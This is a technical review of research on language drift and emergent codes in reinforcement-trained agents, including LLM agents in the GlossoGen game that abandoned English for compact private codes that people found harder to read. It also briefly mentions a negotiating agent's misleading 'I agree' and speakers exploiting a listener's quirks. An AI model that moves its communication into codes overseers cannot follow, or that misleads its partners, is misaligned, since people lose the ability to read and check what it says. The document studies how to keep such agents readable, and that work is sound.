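Here n_k is the number of times the agents have used the symbol, n is the total for all symbols, and α is a constant. Once the counts are large, the fraction is roughly the symbol's share of past use. The penalty is about 0.69 for a symbol with half of all past uses and about 4.6 for one with a hundredth. The agents reduce the penalty by combining a few symbols instead of inventing one for every message.

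This reward depends on the messages themselves, so the experiment isn't a case of training on task reward alone. It still gives English no advantage, because it depends only on how often symbols are used, and any symbol can become common. Mordatch and Abbeel also trained the agents in an unusual way. Instead of using a policy gradient, they calculated directly through a simulation how a small change in an agent's output would affect the final reward.

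The more recent *From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a pure task reward. Two agents share a five-by-five grid with two items of different value. Each agent can see only one item's value, and both have to pick up the more valuable item at the same moment. They gain 1 for success, lose 1 for failure and get a bonus for speed. At every step, each agent sends one of four symbols. The reward has no term for the messages, and each agent learns separately by policy gradient.

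Agents that had trained only with each other succeeded 98.7% of the time together, but only 6.5% of the time when paired with copies of themselves, because each had learned to speak one code and understand another. Either of two changes to the training fixed this. Agents that also practised with themselves succeeded 96.8% of the time with both kinds of partner. Agents trained in a population of three, without self-practice, succeeded 97.7% of the time with others and 94.4% with copies of themselves. An agent with several partners, or with itself as a partner, does better if everyone speaks and understands the same code.

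Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues report five properties of human language in these codes, including compositional structure and *displacement*, which means referring to things that are elsewhere or in the past. To test for displacement, they used a version of the game in which items appear at different times. A simple statistical model could use the messages to predict when and where an item had appeared with better than chance accuracy. The codes generally became more structured as the number of agents grew, up to a point. However, the highest structure score came from a pair of agents that each also practised with itself, and the researchers suspect that this code was fitted too closely to a single partner.

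Codes can also become structured through *iterated learning*, in which each new generation of agents learns from the previous generation's messages, so the codes have to be easy to learn. *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (2020) reports that such training produced highly compositional codes, which carried over better to new meanings. *Intrinsically Motivated Compositional Language Emergence* (2020) summarizes earlier findings that, without such pressure, networks seem to settle more easily on a separate signal for each whole meaning.

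These experiments show that reward-trained agents do not always end up with an unstructured code. Given the right partners, the foraging agents developed some structure without being rewarded for it. That result would count against the argument about English only if developing such structure also led agents to use English.

### Structure without English

The usual measure of compositional structure, *topographic similarity*, is the correlation, across all pairs of meanings, between the distance separating two meanings and the distance separating their messages. The distance between meanings is the number of features that differ, and the distance between messages is the number of symbols that differ. Suppose a red circle is "AC", a red square "AD" and a blue circle "BC". The red circle differs from each of the others in one feature and one symbol, and the red square and blue circle differ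 from each other in two of each, so the correlation is perfect.

Swapping A and B throughout changes none of these counts. A high score can therefore show that a code has parts with stable roles, but neither a high score nor success on new combinations can distinguish English from a relabelled version of it.

One of the five properties in the foraging study is *arbitrariness*, the lack of any natural link between a word and its meaning, which linguists count as a hallmark of human language. A code is arbitrary in this sense if a different code could have been used instead. As evidence, Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues cite agents that worked well together while using codes that were not interchangeable.

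In *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen (2025) searched for the settings of a signalling game that produced codes statistically most similar to human language. They measured similarity by how well training on the invented code prepared a network to learn human languages. Human text therefore influenced the choice of settings but not the agents' own reward, and a code can still score well without containing any English words.

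### The same games with large language models

Since about 2024, researchers have been running these games again with large language models, which can already use English. The models' weights usually stay fixed, and the agents adapt using a record of earlier rounds. These experiments therefore test how agents already fluent in English behave under a given task and channel, without any training on the reward.

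In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two copies of gpt-5.4-mini play a signalling game with eight objects, such as a small red circle. The instructions forbade natural language and told the agents to give different objects different codes. The listener chose among four objects, so chance accuracy was 25%. Here too, agents could succeed without a structured code. With 27 possible messages and a shared table of past successes, they looked up whole messages and reached 82.7% accuracy over the last 50 of 200 rounds, while topographic similarity, the measure of structure, was about zero. Agents with only a record of their last 20 rounds had the most structure (0.35) but lower accuracy (66%). Each figure averages just three runs, and the structure scores varied widely between them.

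In a second experiment, the agents could use English, but each character they sent used up a second of their limited time. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) gave them a fictional medical emergency in which one agent saw an alien patient's symptoms and the other had the list of treatments. Some teams had 2,000 seconds and others 150, and some could discuss their methods freely between rounds. The researchers ran 120 games of 15 rounds with Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4.

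With 2,000 seconds, the agents kept to English and succeeded in 92.1% of rounds. With 150 seconds and time for discussion, many invented codes. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used GPT-2, an older language model, to measure the perplexity of the messages. The mean was about 1,700 for teams with 150 seconds and discussion, compared with 320 for teams with ample time and no discussion. In the most successful Opus run, which saved the patient in 80% of rounds, "TONE6lg12 bell-ring" meant a gentle 12-second tone near all six of the patient's faces, starting from the left. An Opus team that sent the same instruction in clipped English never succeeded. Most teams with 150 seconds failed, even with discussion.

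The codes had reusable parts, since the agents could often write and read combinations they had not used before. Here, the codes became harder for people to read as they became more structured, and the agents stopped using English, which they knew, once it made them fail the task. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise found that models often understood each other's image descriptions better than people did.

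Two smaller models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, stayed close to English on the tight budget and never succeeded. Their success rate was only 30.8% even with ample time, so they may have failed as much because the task was hard for them as because they couldn't invent a code. But when Llama replaced one member of a Sonnet team and saw up to ten earlier rounds, it learned enough of the team's code to succeed in some later rounds.

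## Why agents that start with English move away from it

The networks in the invented-code experiments could not have kept to English, because they had never seen any. If speaker and listener have both learned English from human text, an English message earns the reward from the first round, while a message in some other code usually fails. Whether they keep using English depends on how each update changes the speaker's choice of words and on what the listener learns in the meantime.

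### How an update changes the choice of words

A policy gradient reinforces every word of a successful message, including words that didn't help. Suppose a speaker must identify a photograph of a child on a rock and writes "a punk sitting on a rock". If no other photograph shows a rock, the listener still picks the right one. The update then makes the speaker more likely to use "punk" when describing a child.

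Updates also shift the balance between words that work equally well. Suppose the speaker calls a child "child" with probability 0.6 and "kid" with probability 0.4, and either word always earns a reward of 1. The network holds this preference as a *logit*, the logarithm of the odds, which here is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. After one message, REINFORCE changes the logit as follows:

- if the speaker wrote "child": + step size × reward × (1 − 0.6)
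- if the speaker wrote "kid": − step size × reward × 0.6

With a step size of 0.5, the logit for "child" rises by 0.2 if the speaker writes "child", which moves the word's probability from 0.6 to about 0.65. The logit falls by 0.3 if the speaker writes "kid", which moves the probability to about 0.53. The expected change in the logit is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0, but every update still moves it because the speaker writes only one of the two words.

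The next update starts from the new probability, so chance differences can build up. If the speaker happens to write "child" five times in a row, the word's probability reaches 0.77. The chance of such a run is about one in seven, compared with one in thirteen if the probability had stayed at 0.6.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin et al., 2026) analyses this effect in a simple classifier that can express each answer in several equally correct ways, much as "4" and "four" both answer 2 + 2. If the classifier starts with no preference among them, a single rewarded sample always creates one, even though the average change is zero. Averaging each update over a larger batch of samples slows this movement without stopping it. No preference arises if the update instead weights every possible answer by its exact probability, so the movement comes from learning by sampling.

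Most implementations subtract a number called a *baseline* from the reward. Lewis and colleagues, for example, use a running average. The two-word example has no baseline, and with a baseline of exactly 1, neither word would become more or less likely. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) found that a baseline below the reward makes an agent "committal", meaning that whatever it has just done becomes more likely, even if it was a bad choice. They tested a choice between options worth 1 and 0, with a baseline of −1. Depending on the step size, between 5% and 22% of runs settled on the option worth 0. These runs used a variant called natural policy gradient, which makes larger updates after rare choices, and Chung and colleagues prove a more favourable result for ordinary policy gradient. A real baseline only estimates the reward, so the words in a message that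 happens to earn more than average still become more likely.

When some of the speaker's options fail, training raises the logit of a common word faster than that of a rarer word that earns the same reward, and this doesn't depend on luck. The exact gradient for each word's logit is the word's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose "child" has probability 0.4 and "kid" has 0.2, and both earn a reward of 1, while the remaining 0.4 goes to words that fail and earn 0. The average reward is then 0.6, so the gradient is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for "child" and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for "kid". This favours English at the start of training, when English words are the common ones, but it equally favours an odd word that has become common.

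A word that has become rare may not recover. Suppose "kid" has fallen to a probability of 0.01, with "child" making up the rest. The speaker writes "kid" about once in a hundred messages, and a rewarded update raises its probability only to 0.016. Each use of "child" in between lowers it slightly. These changes cancel on average, so "kid" can come back by chance, but the reward does not push it back toward its original 40%. Continued training on human text would, because people still write "kid".

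### When the listener learns too

When the speaker and listener are trained together, the listener's knowledge of English keeps the speaker using "child" instead of "punk" only for a while. In many of these experiments, the listener sees the right answer after every round, so each time the speaker writes "punk" for a child, the listener learns a little more about what the speaker means by it. Once the listener interprets both words equally well, the reward no longer favours "child".

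*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) analyzes when this kind of mutual adaptation destroys a language. It studies a game with two meanings and two messages, in which the speaker follows the English convention with probability x and the listener with probability y. Training on the reward raises x whenever y is above one half, and raises y whenever x is above one half. The paper proves that both agents end up speaking English if x + y starts above 1, and that both end up using the two messages with their meanings swapped if it starts below 1.

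For example, a listener that follows English 70% of the time will lose it if its speaker follows English only 20% of the time, since 0.7 + 0.2 is less than 1. If the speaker follows English 90% of the time, both agents move toward perfect English. So the objection is right in this game, because two agents that both start with good English keep it. But the proof assumes exact gradients, so it leaves out the effects of sampling. The game also has no spare messages, which could let agents move to another code without losing reward.

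Reward training can even improve an agent's use of a human-designed language. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) taught a speaker a small artificial language, with one word for each of 25 property values, only until it got about 65% of the words right. Training the speaker and a listener on the task alone then raised both their task score and their accuracy in the language. The task score ended higher than the language accuracy, so the listener was correctly interpreting some of the words the speaker got wrong.

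### Three kinds of drift

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) divides language drift into three kinds and proposes a way to measure each. Its examples come from a game about cartoon scenes with two characters, Mike and Jenny.

| Kind | What changes | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Grammar and fluency | "it is camping camping" | Log probability of the message under a language model trained on human text |
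| Semantic | What the words stand for | "tree" used for the ground | Log probability of the message under a model that also sees the image; overlap with human captions |
| Pragmatic | What the listener concludes from a correct sentence | "Mike has a hat", when he has one in both pictures | Success with the agent's own listener minus success with human listeners |

The measures of the three kinds of drift overlap. A garbled message gets a low probability from both models, and it also widens the gap between the two listeners because people can't use it. So the gap is evidence of pragmatic drift only when the messages are fluent and true.

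Lu and colleagues cite an example of structural drift from an earlier dialogue agent, whose "is it a cat?" became "is cat?". The negotiating agents' misleading "I agree" is closer to pragmatic drift. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* gives an example of semantic drift in a much larger network, a reasoning model that began with English and confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

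Semantic drift can happen even when the grammar stays perfect. Jacob and colleagues showed this in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which an instructor gives written orders and an executor controls the army. The two agents first imitated human players, then trained jointly on a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or draw. The instructor could only choose from the 500 most common human orders, so all its messages were well-formed. But after joint training, the executor sometimes built a different unit from the one named in the order, and "swordman" was among the words whose meaning shifted most. The researchers attribute this to spearmen being slightly stronger in this game, so that an executor that misread "swordman" as "spearman" tended to do well. The reward here seems to have favoured the move away from English, rather than merely failing to prevent it.

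The executor still understood a good deal of English. It won 65.7% of games with the instructor it had trained with, compared with 30.3% for the original imitation agents. Paired with the original instructor, which had learned only from people, it won 48.4%. Some of that drop may come from the original instructor's weaker strategy rather than from misunderstanding.

### From French to German by way of English

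Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, designed a task that would let them check every message against what it should have said. They used a collection of 30,000 photographs, each with a caption in French, English and German. The speaker reads the French caption and writes a message. The listener sees only the message and has to produce the German caption. Neither agent sees the English caption during this stage, and the speaker's reward depends only on the German:

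reward = log p(correct German caption | message)

The listener supplies this probability. The speaker learns from the reward by REINFORCE, and the listener learns by supervised training on the correct German. Before the game, the speaker learned to translate French into English and the listener learned to translate English into German, both from transcripts of TED talks, so their shared language at the start was English.

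Lee and colleagues scored both the messages and the final German with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely the word sequences in a translation match those in a human one. Without a length limit, the speaker tended to send the same word repeatedly, because nothing in its reward encouraged it to stop. Long messages automatically lower BLEU, so the researchers allowed no message to be longer than its French source. The drift they report is in addition to this repetition.

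| Training | English messages (BLEU) | Final German (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Speaker frozen, listener trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Reward on the German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| + image reward | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| + language-model reward (Wikipedia) | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| + language-model reward (MS COCO captions) | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| + language-model reward (Flickr30k captions) | 24.85 | 27.60 |
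| + language-model reward (all three) | 23.60 | 27.67 |
| + both rewards (Wikipedia) | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| + both rewards (MS COCO captions) | 26.24 | 27.86 |
| + both rewards (Flickr30k captions) | 25.99 | 27.82 |
| + both rewards (all three) | 24.75 | 28.08 |

Training on the German score alone raised that score by about 8 points and cut the English score by more than half. Most of the gain did not require any change in the messages, since the German score still rose by 6 points with the speaker frozen, as the listener adapted from talks to captions. Training the speaker as well added only 2 points, and that gain is uncertain because the German scores had a standard deviation of 1.48 across the three runs.

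The speaker's messages show that its English got worse, and that BLEU did not fall merely because it chose good English words that differed from the reference. Given a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the speaker wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table". The listener turned this into good German about an older man in a black shirt. In another run, the speaker used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where the English reference had "child". Nothing in the training data connected the two words, so the agents must have learned this meaning during the game.

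The agents lost grammatical words most readily. On a test set of TED talks, the reward-trained speaker produced "to" in 22% of the cases where the human translation had it. Lee and colleagues suggest that the listener mainly needs the content words, so the reward does little to preserve the rest. The speaker's messages were also repetitive. On the photo captions, they averaged 9.2 different words, down from 12.0 before the game.

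### Why fluent messages can lose their meaning

To keep the messages closer to English, Lee and colleagues also rewarded the speaker according to the log probability that a separate language model, trained on English text, gave each message. Unlike a supervised likelihood term, which trains the agent on what people wrote, this term scores what the agent writes. The English score recovered to between 21.63 and 25.05, depending on the language model's training text. Photo captions worked better than Wikipedia.

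But the language model isn't given the French caption, so its score reflects only how likely a message is as English, not whether it is a correct translation. Lee and colleagues give the example of an intended message about two elephants and a lion, for which "Democracy is a political system" would still score well. Similarly, "a punk sitting on a rock" is fluent English, so the speaker could keep using "punk" for children without much penalty. The researchers found a few such swaps in the agents trained with the language-model reward.

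Recall of individual words shows the same limit. The language-model reward raised the speaker's recall of "to" from 22% to 55%, but recall of nouns rose only from 38% to 39% and of verbs from 17% to 18%. Recall of adjectives fell from 32% to 21%. In the message about the old man, the speaker's grammar improved, but it no longer described the jacket as black. The speaker also began adding quotation marks, which are common in the language models' training text and rare in captions.

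Lee and colleagues therefore added a reward for matching the photograph. A separate model, trained on photographs and their captions, estimated how well each message picked out the right image. Together, the two rewards raised the English score to as much as 26.24, close to where it started. They also improved recall of nouns, verbs and adjectives, and the researchers found no word swaps like "punk" in these agents. The image reward alone had little effect (14.20), partly because BLEU measures a message's form, and a message can match a photograph without being a grammatical sentence.

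All nine versions with extra rewards also produced better German than the agents that trained on the German alone. This is evidence against the popular idea that agents leave English because they have found something more efficient. The drifted code was worse than English, whereas a code that only relabelled English words would have earned as much reward as English does. The agents had reached it by trial and error, choosing each word from a vocabulary of about 20,000, and Lee and colleagues think that the extra rewards helped by narrowing this search. The separate models also added knowledge of English and of photographs that the unconstrained agents didn't have, so the higher scores are not entirely due to staying closer to English.

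Besides the task reward, the speaker got a bonus for unpredictable word choices. This bonus encourages exploration, but it also discourages the speaker from strongly preferring the usual English word, so it may have contributed to the drift. Lu and colleagues repeated the game without the bonus and replaced the policy gradient with an approximate gradient passed from the listener's German directly back to the speaker. The agents still drifted. Over five runs, the German score rose by 11.3 points and the English score fell by 10.2. Limiting the length of the messages reduced the fall to 6.0 points. With the speaker frozen, the German score rose by only 5.3 points, so the speaker's learning mattered more here than in the original experiment.

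Lu and colleagues also tried a countermeasure that periodically retrained the speaker, and they switched it off after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps. Each time, the English score began to fall sharply while the German score kept improving. Staying close to English for thousands of steps did not keep the agents there once they were trained on the task alone.

### Describing a scene to a person

BLEU scores don't measure whether a person would understand the messages, so Lazaridou and colleagues asked people to play their game. The speaker and listener see the same two cartoon scenes, but only the speaker knows which is the target. It describes the target for the listener to pick out. The reward is 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. The scenes come from a collection of 10,000, each with about six human-written captions.

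With pairs of similar scenes, where guessing gives 50%, people who heard a randomly chosen human caption of the target picked correctly 81% of the time. They picked correctly 97% of the time when a person had chosen the caption to set the target apart from the other scene.

Most of the speakers started as a captioning network trained on the human captions to describe a single scene. Lazaridou and colleagues trained the speakers with a joint listener, which learned alongside the speaker. They tested each speaker with that listener, with a fixed listener that had learned from human captions, and with people, collecting 400 human choices per speaker.

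| Speaker | Joint listener | Fixed listener | People | Fluency (log probability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No English, reward only | 98% | not given | 50% | not given |
| Captioner, no reward training | 77% | 73% | 78% | −8.6 |
| Captioner, reward only | 82% | 63% | 62% | −442.0 |
| Captioner, reward and KL penalty | 79% | 77% | 69% | −11.8 |
| Reward and captioning together, captioning weight 0.1 | 94% | 71% | 71% | −18.1 |
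| Reward and captioning together, captioning weight 1 | 90% | 69% | 69% | −10.7 |
| Reranking by fit to the scenes | 92% | 81% | 81% | −10.2 |
| Reranking by fit and caption probability | 91% | 83% | 78% | −9.0 |
| Reranking with a model of the listener | 83% | 84% | 86% | −10.0 |

The speaker that began with no English did best with its own listener, while people could only guess at its meaning. It had some advantages over the captioner, which had a vocabulary of 2,685 words and saw only the target. The speaker used just 100 symbols and could see both scenes.

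Training the captioner on the reward alone improved its success with the joint listener by 5 percentage points but reduced its success with people by 16 points. It wrote messages such as "it is camping" followed by "camping" repeated several times. Its overlap with human captions fell from 73% to 33% for single words, and from 30% to zero for sequences of three words. People still did better than chance with its messages, so the captioner kept some benefit from starting with English.

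Two of the remedies kept human text in the training objective. The KL penalty penalized the speaker for moving away from the original captioner, and combined training added the original captioning loss, a supervised likelihood term, to the reward. Both made the messages far more fluent. With human listeners, however, all three speakers trained in these ways scored between 69% and 71%, below the 78% of the captioner before any reward training. Raising the weight on captioning from 0.1 to 1 improved fluency but did not help human listeners. As in the translation game, a fluent message could be wrong. For example, the speaker with the KL penalty described Mike as being on the tent when he was sitting on the ground.

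Combined training again helped with the task itself, raising success with the joint listener from 82% with the reward alone to 94%. The KL penalty lowered success by 3 points.

In the remaining speakers, the frozen captioner proposed 20 captions of the target. Reward training affected only a second component, the *reranker*, which chose one of them. One version chose the caption that best fitted the target and not the other scene, with or without factoring in the probability the captioner assigned to it. Another estimated how likely a listener would be to pick the target after hearing each caption, and combined this with the caption's probability. This version reached 86% with people and was the only speaker in the table that significantly outperformed the captioner.

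Reranking prevents the reward from changing how the captioner forms sentences. It does not fully prevent semantic drift, because the captioner sometimes generates wrong descriptions and the reranker can learn to choose them. For example, one reranker chose "the tent is in the tree" for a tent on the ground. The rerankers also had access to both scenes and the fine-tuned speakers didn't, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of freezing the captioner.

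### Correct English that people misunderstand

To isolate pragmatic drift, Lazaridou and colleagues had a reranker choose only from captions people wrote for the target, so all its messages were fluent and true. The researchers then let more and more of the two agents learn from the game.

| Parts that learned in addition to the listener's language network | Joint listener | People |
|---|---|---|
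| Reranker | 88% | 92% |
| Reranker and speaker's image network | 92% | 90% |
| Reranker and both agents' image networks | 96% | 88% |

As the agents became better at playing together, people did slightly worse with the same kind of messages. Once, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat" when this was true of both scenes. A person could only guess, but the agent listener picked the target. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the agents may have come to use the sentence for something more specific, such as a yellow hat or a difference in pixel brightness. The 4-point fall for people is small enough that some of it may be due to chance. The gap between human and agent listeners is more convincing evidence, because it went from 4 points in people's favour to 8 points against them.

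Training with a listener that cannot adapt should reduce the problem if the listener's adaptation causes it. Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four of their speakers with the fixed listener. Success with people rose from 69% to 75% for the speaker with the KL penalty, and from 81% to 86% for the reranker that considered only the fit to the scenes. It barely changed for the reranker with a model of the listener (86% to 87%), and it fell from 71% to 68% for the speaker given combined training with the lower captioning weight. The speaker with the KL penalty still did no better with people than the captioner did before any reward training.

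A speaker can also learn to exploit a fixed listener's quirks. The reranker that succeeded 86% of the time with people succeeded 93% of the time with the fixed listener it had trained on, even though that listener had learned its English from human captions.

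## How a supervised likelihood term changes the optimum

Freezing the listener still leaves wording out of the speaker's objective. A supervised likelihood term puts it in, so that training maximises a combined score:

combined score = average reward − λ × cross-entropy on human text

The average reward is taken over messages the speaker writes. The cross-entropy is the average of −log p(message) over messages people wrote, where p is the speaker's probability for the whole message (counting by message is simpler here than by word). The weight λ sets how much extra reward offsets a given loss of fit to human text.

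Lazaridou and colleagues trained two of their speakers on this objective, with captions as the human text and λ set to 0.1 or 1. Lewis and colleagues approximated it by alternating reward updates with supervised ones. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar term to stop a language model forgetting what it has learned, adding a weighted loss on old training data to the loss on a new task.

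Cross-entropy has two parts:

cross-entropy = entropy of human text + KL(human ‖ speaker)

The entropy measures how varied people's messages are, and training the speaker cannot change it. The other part is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for any two distributions P and Q is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × log(P(y) / Q(y))

It is zero when the speaker uses every message exactly as often as people do, and positive otherwise.

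### Codes that earn the same reward

Suppose the speaker can express a meaning with an English form or with a private code word. It uses the English form with probability p and the code word otherwise. In human text, the English form appears 99% of the time and the other string 1% of the time. If both earn the same reward, p has no effect on the reward, and the cross-entropy is

−0.99 × log p − 0.01 × log(1 − p)

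The supervised loss is lowest at p = 0.99, the human frequency. Every value of p is equally good when λ = 0, but any positive λ makes the human frequency the only optimum.

The supervised term's average pull on a word's logit is λ times the difference between how often people use the word and how often the speaker does. If people write "kid" 40% of the time and the speaker's probability of using it has fallen to 1%, the pull is 0.39λ toward "kid".

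A small λ may still have little effect in a training run of ordinary length. In the earlier example of "child" and "kid", each reward update moved the logit by 0.2 or 0.3. With the same step size of 0.5, a λ of 0.01 and a gap of 0.1, an average supervised update would move it by only 0.0005. The speaker's preference could drift far before updates this small brought it back.

### When a private code earns more

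Now suppose the code word earns 1 and the English form 0. The reward pushes the logit for English down by p(1 − p), and the supervised term pushes it up by λ(0.99 − p). The optimum is where they balance:

p(1 − p) = λ(0.99 − p)

With λ = 1 this becomes p² − 2p + 0.99 = 0, which gives p = 0.9. Other weights give very different results.

| λ | Share of English at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 10 | 98.9% |
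| 1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.1 | 9.9% |
| 0.01 | 1.0% |

The optimum depends on the weight λ relative to the code's reward advantage. If the code earned 0.01 more instead of 1, the reward would favor it a hundredth as strongly, and λ = 0.1 would keep English at 98.9%. In the translation game, drifted messages produced worse German than messages closer to English did, so a small weight might have been enough. The alien patient game might have needed a larger weight, because teams that kept to English on the tight budget mostly failed.

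For any number of messages, the optimum is

p(message) = λ × human frequency / (Λ − reward)

where Λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive this formula with a reference model in place of human text, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also derives it. Both require Λ to be above the highest reward. In the two-word example with λ = 1, Λ is 1.1, and the formula gives 0.99/1.1 = 0.9 for English and 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 for the code.

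GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this optimum can also include messages that never occur in the reference distribution, if they earn more reward. Suppose people never write the code word, and it earns A more than English. At the optimum, a share λ/A of messages is in English, or all of them once λ reaches A. The rest can be split in any proportion among the strings that earn the top reward. The supervised term does not distinguish among codes that people never write, so the symmetry of the signalling game returns for those codes.

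### A limit on the loss of fit

The combined score also limits how far the speaker's fit to human text can worsen, even if training never finds the optimum. Let R be the average reward and C the cross-entropy per message. If the combined score at the end of training is no worse than at the start, then

R(end) − λ × C(end) ≥ R(start) − λ × C(start)

and therefore

C(end) − C(start) ≤ (R(end) − R(start)) / λ

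With rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward can rise by at most 1, so the cross-entropy can rise by at most 1/λ. If the speaker starts with an average reward of 0.8, the reward can rise by at most 0.2, which lowers the limit to 0.2/λ.

For human messages of 20 words, the limit works out as follows. (A nat is the unit of cross-entropy when the logarithms are natural ones.)

| λ | Largest rise per message | Largest rise per word | Perplexity multiplied by at most |
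|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 nat | 0.05 nats | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 10 nats | 0.5 nats | 1.65 |
| 0.01 | 100 nats | 5 nats | 148 |

For comparison, the reward-trained negotiator of 2017 lost about 0.07 nats per word on human test dialogues.

Researchers differ in whether they sum the cross-entropy over the message or average it over its words. With averaging, 1/λ limits the rise in cross-entropy per word, so λ = 0.1 would let perplexity grow by a factor of about 22,000. Lazaridou and colleagues summed the cross-entropy over the caption. Their rewards ran from −1 to 1, which doubles the limit to 2/λ. They also gave the speaker a bonus for unpredictable word choices, which this bound leaves out.

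The bound applies to how well the speaker predicts human messages, and a speaker can predict them fairly well while hardly ever writing any. For example, a speaker might write English in one message out of 22,000 and a private code in the rest. Each human message then has 1/22,000 of its former probability, which lowers its log-likelihood by about 10 nats, roughly the drop that λ = 0.1 allows. Almost all of that drop can come from the first word, because nothing before it indicates which language the message is in. After an English first word, the speaker can predict the other 19 words as well as before.

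So an average rise of half a nat per word can mean that the speaker's English is slightly odd throughout, or that the speaker has good English but almost never uses it. The optimum is less extreme than the bound allows. If λ = 0.1 and a code that people never write gets a reward 1 higher than English, the optimal speaker still uses English in 10% of messages.

### Human text from other situations

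These calculations assume that the human text shows what people write in the situations the speaker faces. Captions nearly meet this assumption because each one is paired with a picture. A speaker that swapped "hat" and "ball" would give a low probability to the human caption of a picture with a hat in it, and the supervised term would push the speaker back toward the usual meanings.

Training on text from outside the game gives less protection. *Forgetting in Language Models* argues that a large model with enough capacity should be able to learn new data without changing its predictions on past data. The same capacity would let a speaker predict newspaper articles perfectly and still use a private code in the game, with no loss in the combined score. In practice, the two tasks share the network's weights, so training on one often affects the other, but the objective doesn't guarantee it.

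### Penalising distance from a reference model

Many researchers keep the speaker near a reference model, a frozen copy trained on human text, instead of continuing to train on the text itself:

penalised score = average reward − β × KL(speaker ‖ reference)

Here the divergence is the average of log(speaker's probability / reference probability) over the speaker's own messages. Computing it requires no further human text, and it applies to every message the speaker writes during the task.

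In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) tried this on music. They trained a recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 files, then rewarded it for following rules of composition, such as staying in key and not repeating a note too often. A version trained on the rules alone ended up choosing notes that the original network typically gave a probability of about 0.026, no better than random choice among the 38 options. Versions whose objective also included the original network's note probabilities stayed closer to it over three million training steps. They still learned the rules. For example, almost none of their notes belonged to an excessively repeated passage, compared with 63.3% of the original network's.

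In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the penalty to GPT-2, an early large language model. In one task, the model had to continue a book passage in a positive tone, and the reward was learned from people's choices between continuations. These people judged only the style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. They expected incoherent continuations without it. For this task, they adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at 10 nats per 24-token continuation, or about 0.4 nats per token (a word or piece of a word).

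The best possible speaker under this score uses each message with probability

p*(message) = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve the formula for the reward, which gives β × log(p* × Z / reference probability), and put this into the penalised score. The reference probabilities cancel, leaving

penalised score = β × log Z − β × KL(speaker ‖ p*)

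The first term is constant, and the second is zero only when the speaker matches p*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same short proof and notes that the result was already well known.

### The penalty as Bayesian inference

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by how well the evidence fits and then renormalises. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that p* has this form. The reference model is the prior, and exp(reward/β) measures how well the evidence fits. In their example, the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the optimum is then exactly the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

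The translation game fits this reading well because Lee and colleagues rewarded the speaker with log p(correct German caption | message). If they had also frozen the listener and added a KL penalty with β = 1 and the original speaker as the reference, the best speaker would have been Bayesian. For each French caption, it would have weighted the English messages the original speaker might write by the probability the listener gave the correct German caption after reading them. If the listener learns too, these weights change during training and can come to favour "punk".

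Other rewards need not be log probabilities, and β then determines how strong the evidence is. With β = 0.2, a reward of 1 makes a message about 148 times as likely relative to one with a reward of 0. With β = 0.05, the factor is about 485 million.

Korbak and colleagues were mainly concerned with variety. With the reward alone, the optimal model uses only the messages with the highest reward, and if there is just one, it writes nothing else. They argue that KL-penalised training succeeds more because it matches a target distribution than because it maximises reward, and that reinforcement learning is therefore a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. But the target distribution can also be narrow. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with a commonly used KL penalty weight (β) of 0.001, if two otherwise equally likely texts differ in reward by only 0.1, the higher-reward text becomes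 more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

Actual training only approaches the optimum. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimum, and they found that the model was still significantly short of it after two million practice texts. Further training mostly closed the gap. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a given distance from the reference.

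### How the weight decides between English and a code

If two messages earn the same reward, exp(reward/β) is the same for both, so their relative odds at the optimum are the same as in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues note that this holds for any β above zero and for a penalty in either direction. An unfamiliar code that earns only the same reward as English therefore becomes no more likely relative to English than it was in the reference model.

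Now suppose that the reference model gives an English message a probability of 0.2 and a code word 0.000001, and that the code word earns 1 more. The odds of code to English are

(0.000001 / 0.2) × exp(1/β)

| β | Odds of code to English |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0007 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 to 1 |
| 0.08 | 1.3 to 1 |
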